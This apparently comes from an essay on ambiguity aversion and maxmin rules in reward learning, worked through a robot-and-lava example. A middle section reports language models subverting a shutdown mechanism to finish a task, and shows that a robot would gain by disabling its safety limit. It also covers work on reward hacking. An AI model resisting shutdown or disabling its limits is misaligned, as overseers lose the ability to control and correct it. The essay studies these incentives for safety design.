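A more modest defense treats ambiguity aversion as a useful heuristic for agents with limited time and computing power. An ideal reasoner might have a single probability for everything, but a limited one might know only that an event has a probability between 10% and 20%. That is often enough to decide, and the agent can think harder only when it isn't. A limited agent also need not copy every feature of the ideal. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, the tax rate on the highest earner's last dollar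 should be zero, but a government that cannot work out the rest of the ideal schedule has little reason to adopt that part. This defense supports ambiguity aversion as a useful rule, not as a standard of rationality, and it weakens as agents become able to do the ideal reasoner's calculations.

### Does the robot ask about the lava?

If the robot could ask Alice about the lava before choosing a route, it would go around the lava if lava is bad and through it otherwise. The results would be −9, −5 and 5 for the three candidates, or −3 on average. The averaging robot expected −5 without asking, so it would accept a loss of up to 2 to get the answer.

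The maxmin robot would not give up any reward to ask whether lava is bad. Its worst case is −9 whether or not it asks, because it may learn that lava is bad. If asking reduces its reward by any amount, the robot takes the detour without asking, and Alice never finds out that it was unsure.

The maxmin robot asks only when it has no tolerable default. Suppose the way around the lava crosses ice, and exactly one of the two surfaces carries a penalty of 10. The robot's best worst case is −15 without asking and −9 with asking, so it would accept a penalty of up to 6 to ask, or up to 3 if it could choose its route by tossing a coin. A designer who gives a maxmin robot a safe way out also removes its reason to ask questions.

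Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be important and left them to later work. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice forgot to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one in training. The assistant asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so it learns that she dislikes overnight flights. With simulated answers, as few as five small questions led to better choices in new situations than the original method did. But this assistant plans with the average reward, so it is not ambiguity-averse.

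*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with worst-case planning. The robot chooses the question it expects to be most informative, given its probabilities, and asks a fixed number of questions about each batch of new maps. It uses the worst case only to choose its path, not to decide whether to ask, so it avoids the maxmin robot's silence. In simulations, it adapted quickly to terrain it had not seen.

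Later methods help designers find what they forgot. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for situations where the current reward would lead to bad behavior and asks the designer about them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot look for aspects of a task that varied widely between people's demonstrations. Wide variation suggests that the demonstrations had not settled how the robot should treat that aspect. The robot then explained in words what it was unsure about and asked for demonstrations that addressed it. In simulations and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the intended reward better than asking random questions did.

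### Does it learn?

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* can learn because it draws its candidates from a belief that changes with evidence. If Alice's answers lower the probability that lava is bad from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that a sample of 100 candidates includes one in which lava is bad falls from 63% to 1%, and the robot will usually take the direct route. The robot should respond to evidence this way if the candidate set is a belief.

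But the robot's confidence also depends on how careful it assumes Alice is. With β = 1, it gave a 12% probability to grass costing 1, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly include that candidate. If it assumed Alice was more careful, with β = 4, the same evidence would lower the probability to 0.03%, and the sample would include it only about 3% of the time. A robot that overestimates its designer's care will therefore rule out candidates too soon.

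This is a good reason for a safety limit that ignores some evidence. Alice might, for instance, require "lava is harmful" to stay in the set until she removes it herself, whatever the robot infers from her silence, since she may not have looked at its route. The drawback is that the robot keeps making the detour even if lava is harmless, until someone reviews the limit.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a set that resembles a safety limit. The method trains an agent for the worst case over every true reward whose correlation with the written reward equals a chosen number r. Across a wide range of correlations, the resulting agents earned more reward on average, and more consistently, than agents trained with an earlier method. The set would be partly a belief if the designer measured r in a familiar setting, but it would also express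 her tolerance for error if she set r low to be safe.

### Would it want its own rule changed?

A maxmin robot would choose not to switch to averaging, because averaging would take it through the lava, with a worst case of −15 instead of −9. But if it updates on facts alone, it may want a different updating rule. In the coin example, the agent with foresight would have given up as much as 1.5 to be rebuilt as a plan-keeping agent.

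A robot that averages but has a separate limit forbidding unfamiliar terrain has a stronger reason to want a change. By its own calculation, the direct route is worth −5 and the detour −9, so it would gain 4 on average by disabling the limit, and the designer would have to prevent it from doing so.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, suggest a way to avoid this problem for shutdown commands. They cite experiments in which language models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They would give the shutdown command lexical priority, so that no amount of reward from the task can outweigh it. The limit is then one of the agent's preferences rather than a belief about probabilities.

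If Alice gave avoiding lava the same priority, the robot would have nothing to gain by disabling the limit. But it would also take a detour of any length to avoid a single square of lava. Lexical priority is therefore better suited to a few commands that should never be overridden than to ordinary hazards.

Benavoli and colleagues also treat uncertainty as a belief that the robot needs. They prove that if people sometimes choose badly, a robot will stay under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what people want. A limit on what the robot may do cannot replace that uncertainty.

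### Whose attitude to uncertainty should it have?

If the candidate set partly expresses a tolerance for error, someone has to decide whose tolerance it should express. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) discusses this question for risk, where the probabilities are known. An artificial agent might act for its user or for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once.

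In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who faces a hundred such cases expects to save 150 people by always taking the gamble, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that agents acting for users may need to be risk averse, whereas agents acting for designers should be risk neutral in each choice.

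Thoma's argument for designers assumes that the cases are independent, so that good and bad luck nearly cancel out, but uncertainty about a reward often doesn't cancel out. Suppose 1,000 robots can each cross unfamiliar terrain, which has a 30% chance of adding 10 to the usual penalty of 5. The detour again has a penalty of 9. If each robot meets a different terrain and the chances are independent, the total penalty will be close to 8,000, almost certainly less than the 9,000 for detours. If they all meet lava and Alice's attitude to it is the only unknown, the total is 5,000 with probability 70% and 15,000 with probability 30%. A designer who dislikes large losses could then reasonably prefer the detours. So Thoma's case for neutrality is weaker when many robots share one uncertain reward, although this makes caution permissible, not required.

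Clatterbuck and colleagues use another distinction of Thoma's. Someone who takes risks for another person might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, required to use one particular attitude, or required to use the other person's. They think a proxy agent should adopt its user's attitude, but an off-the-shelf tool need not.

Often the developer does not know the user's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that in that case one should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. If the seat belts in her carpool were broken, she would need everyone's permission to drive without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of depriving them of gains. An investor can fairly complain about an adviser who is too timid, and so could Alice if her robot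 drove past the pot of gold. They conclude that the choice of default depends partly on the developer's own attitude to risk.

### Why a designer might still install the maxmin rule

A designer who maximizes expected utility could install the maxmin rule without following it herself, because she is choosing between robots and can assign probabilities to their mistakes as well as to the terrain.

Suppose Alice thinks that 10% of unfamiliar terrains are harmful and that crossing one adds a cost of 100. A robot that averages over its learned rewards recognizes some of the harmful terrains and goes around them, but it misses a share e and drives through. It also drives through all the harmless ones. Its expected result is

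0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × ((1 − e) × (−9) + e × (−105)) = −5.4 − 9.6e

A maxmin robot always goes around and gets −9. Alice should therefore install it if the averaging robot would miss more than 37.5% of harmful terrains. If the harm were 1,000, the threshold would be 3.6%.

However, Alice could do at least as well by giving a robot her own probabilities. If harm lowers the payoff by 100, a robot that gives every unfamiliar terrain a 10% chance of being harmful values driving through at −15, so it also takes the detour. If harm lowers the payoff by only 10, it drives through and gets −6 on average, while the maxmin robot still takes the detour and gets −9. Alice has a reason to prefer the maxmin robot only if she can't give a robot her own judgment in a form it will apply correctly, perhaps because it will meet things she hasn't thought of or because she can't check the weights it learned.

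Alice may not know e either. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the averaging robot's expected result lies between about −6.4 and −11.2. If she treats all values in that range as equally likely, the expected result is about −8.8, so she would install the averaging robot. If she followed the maxmin rule herself, she would install the maxmin robot.
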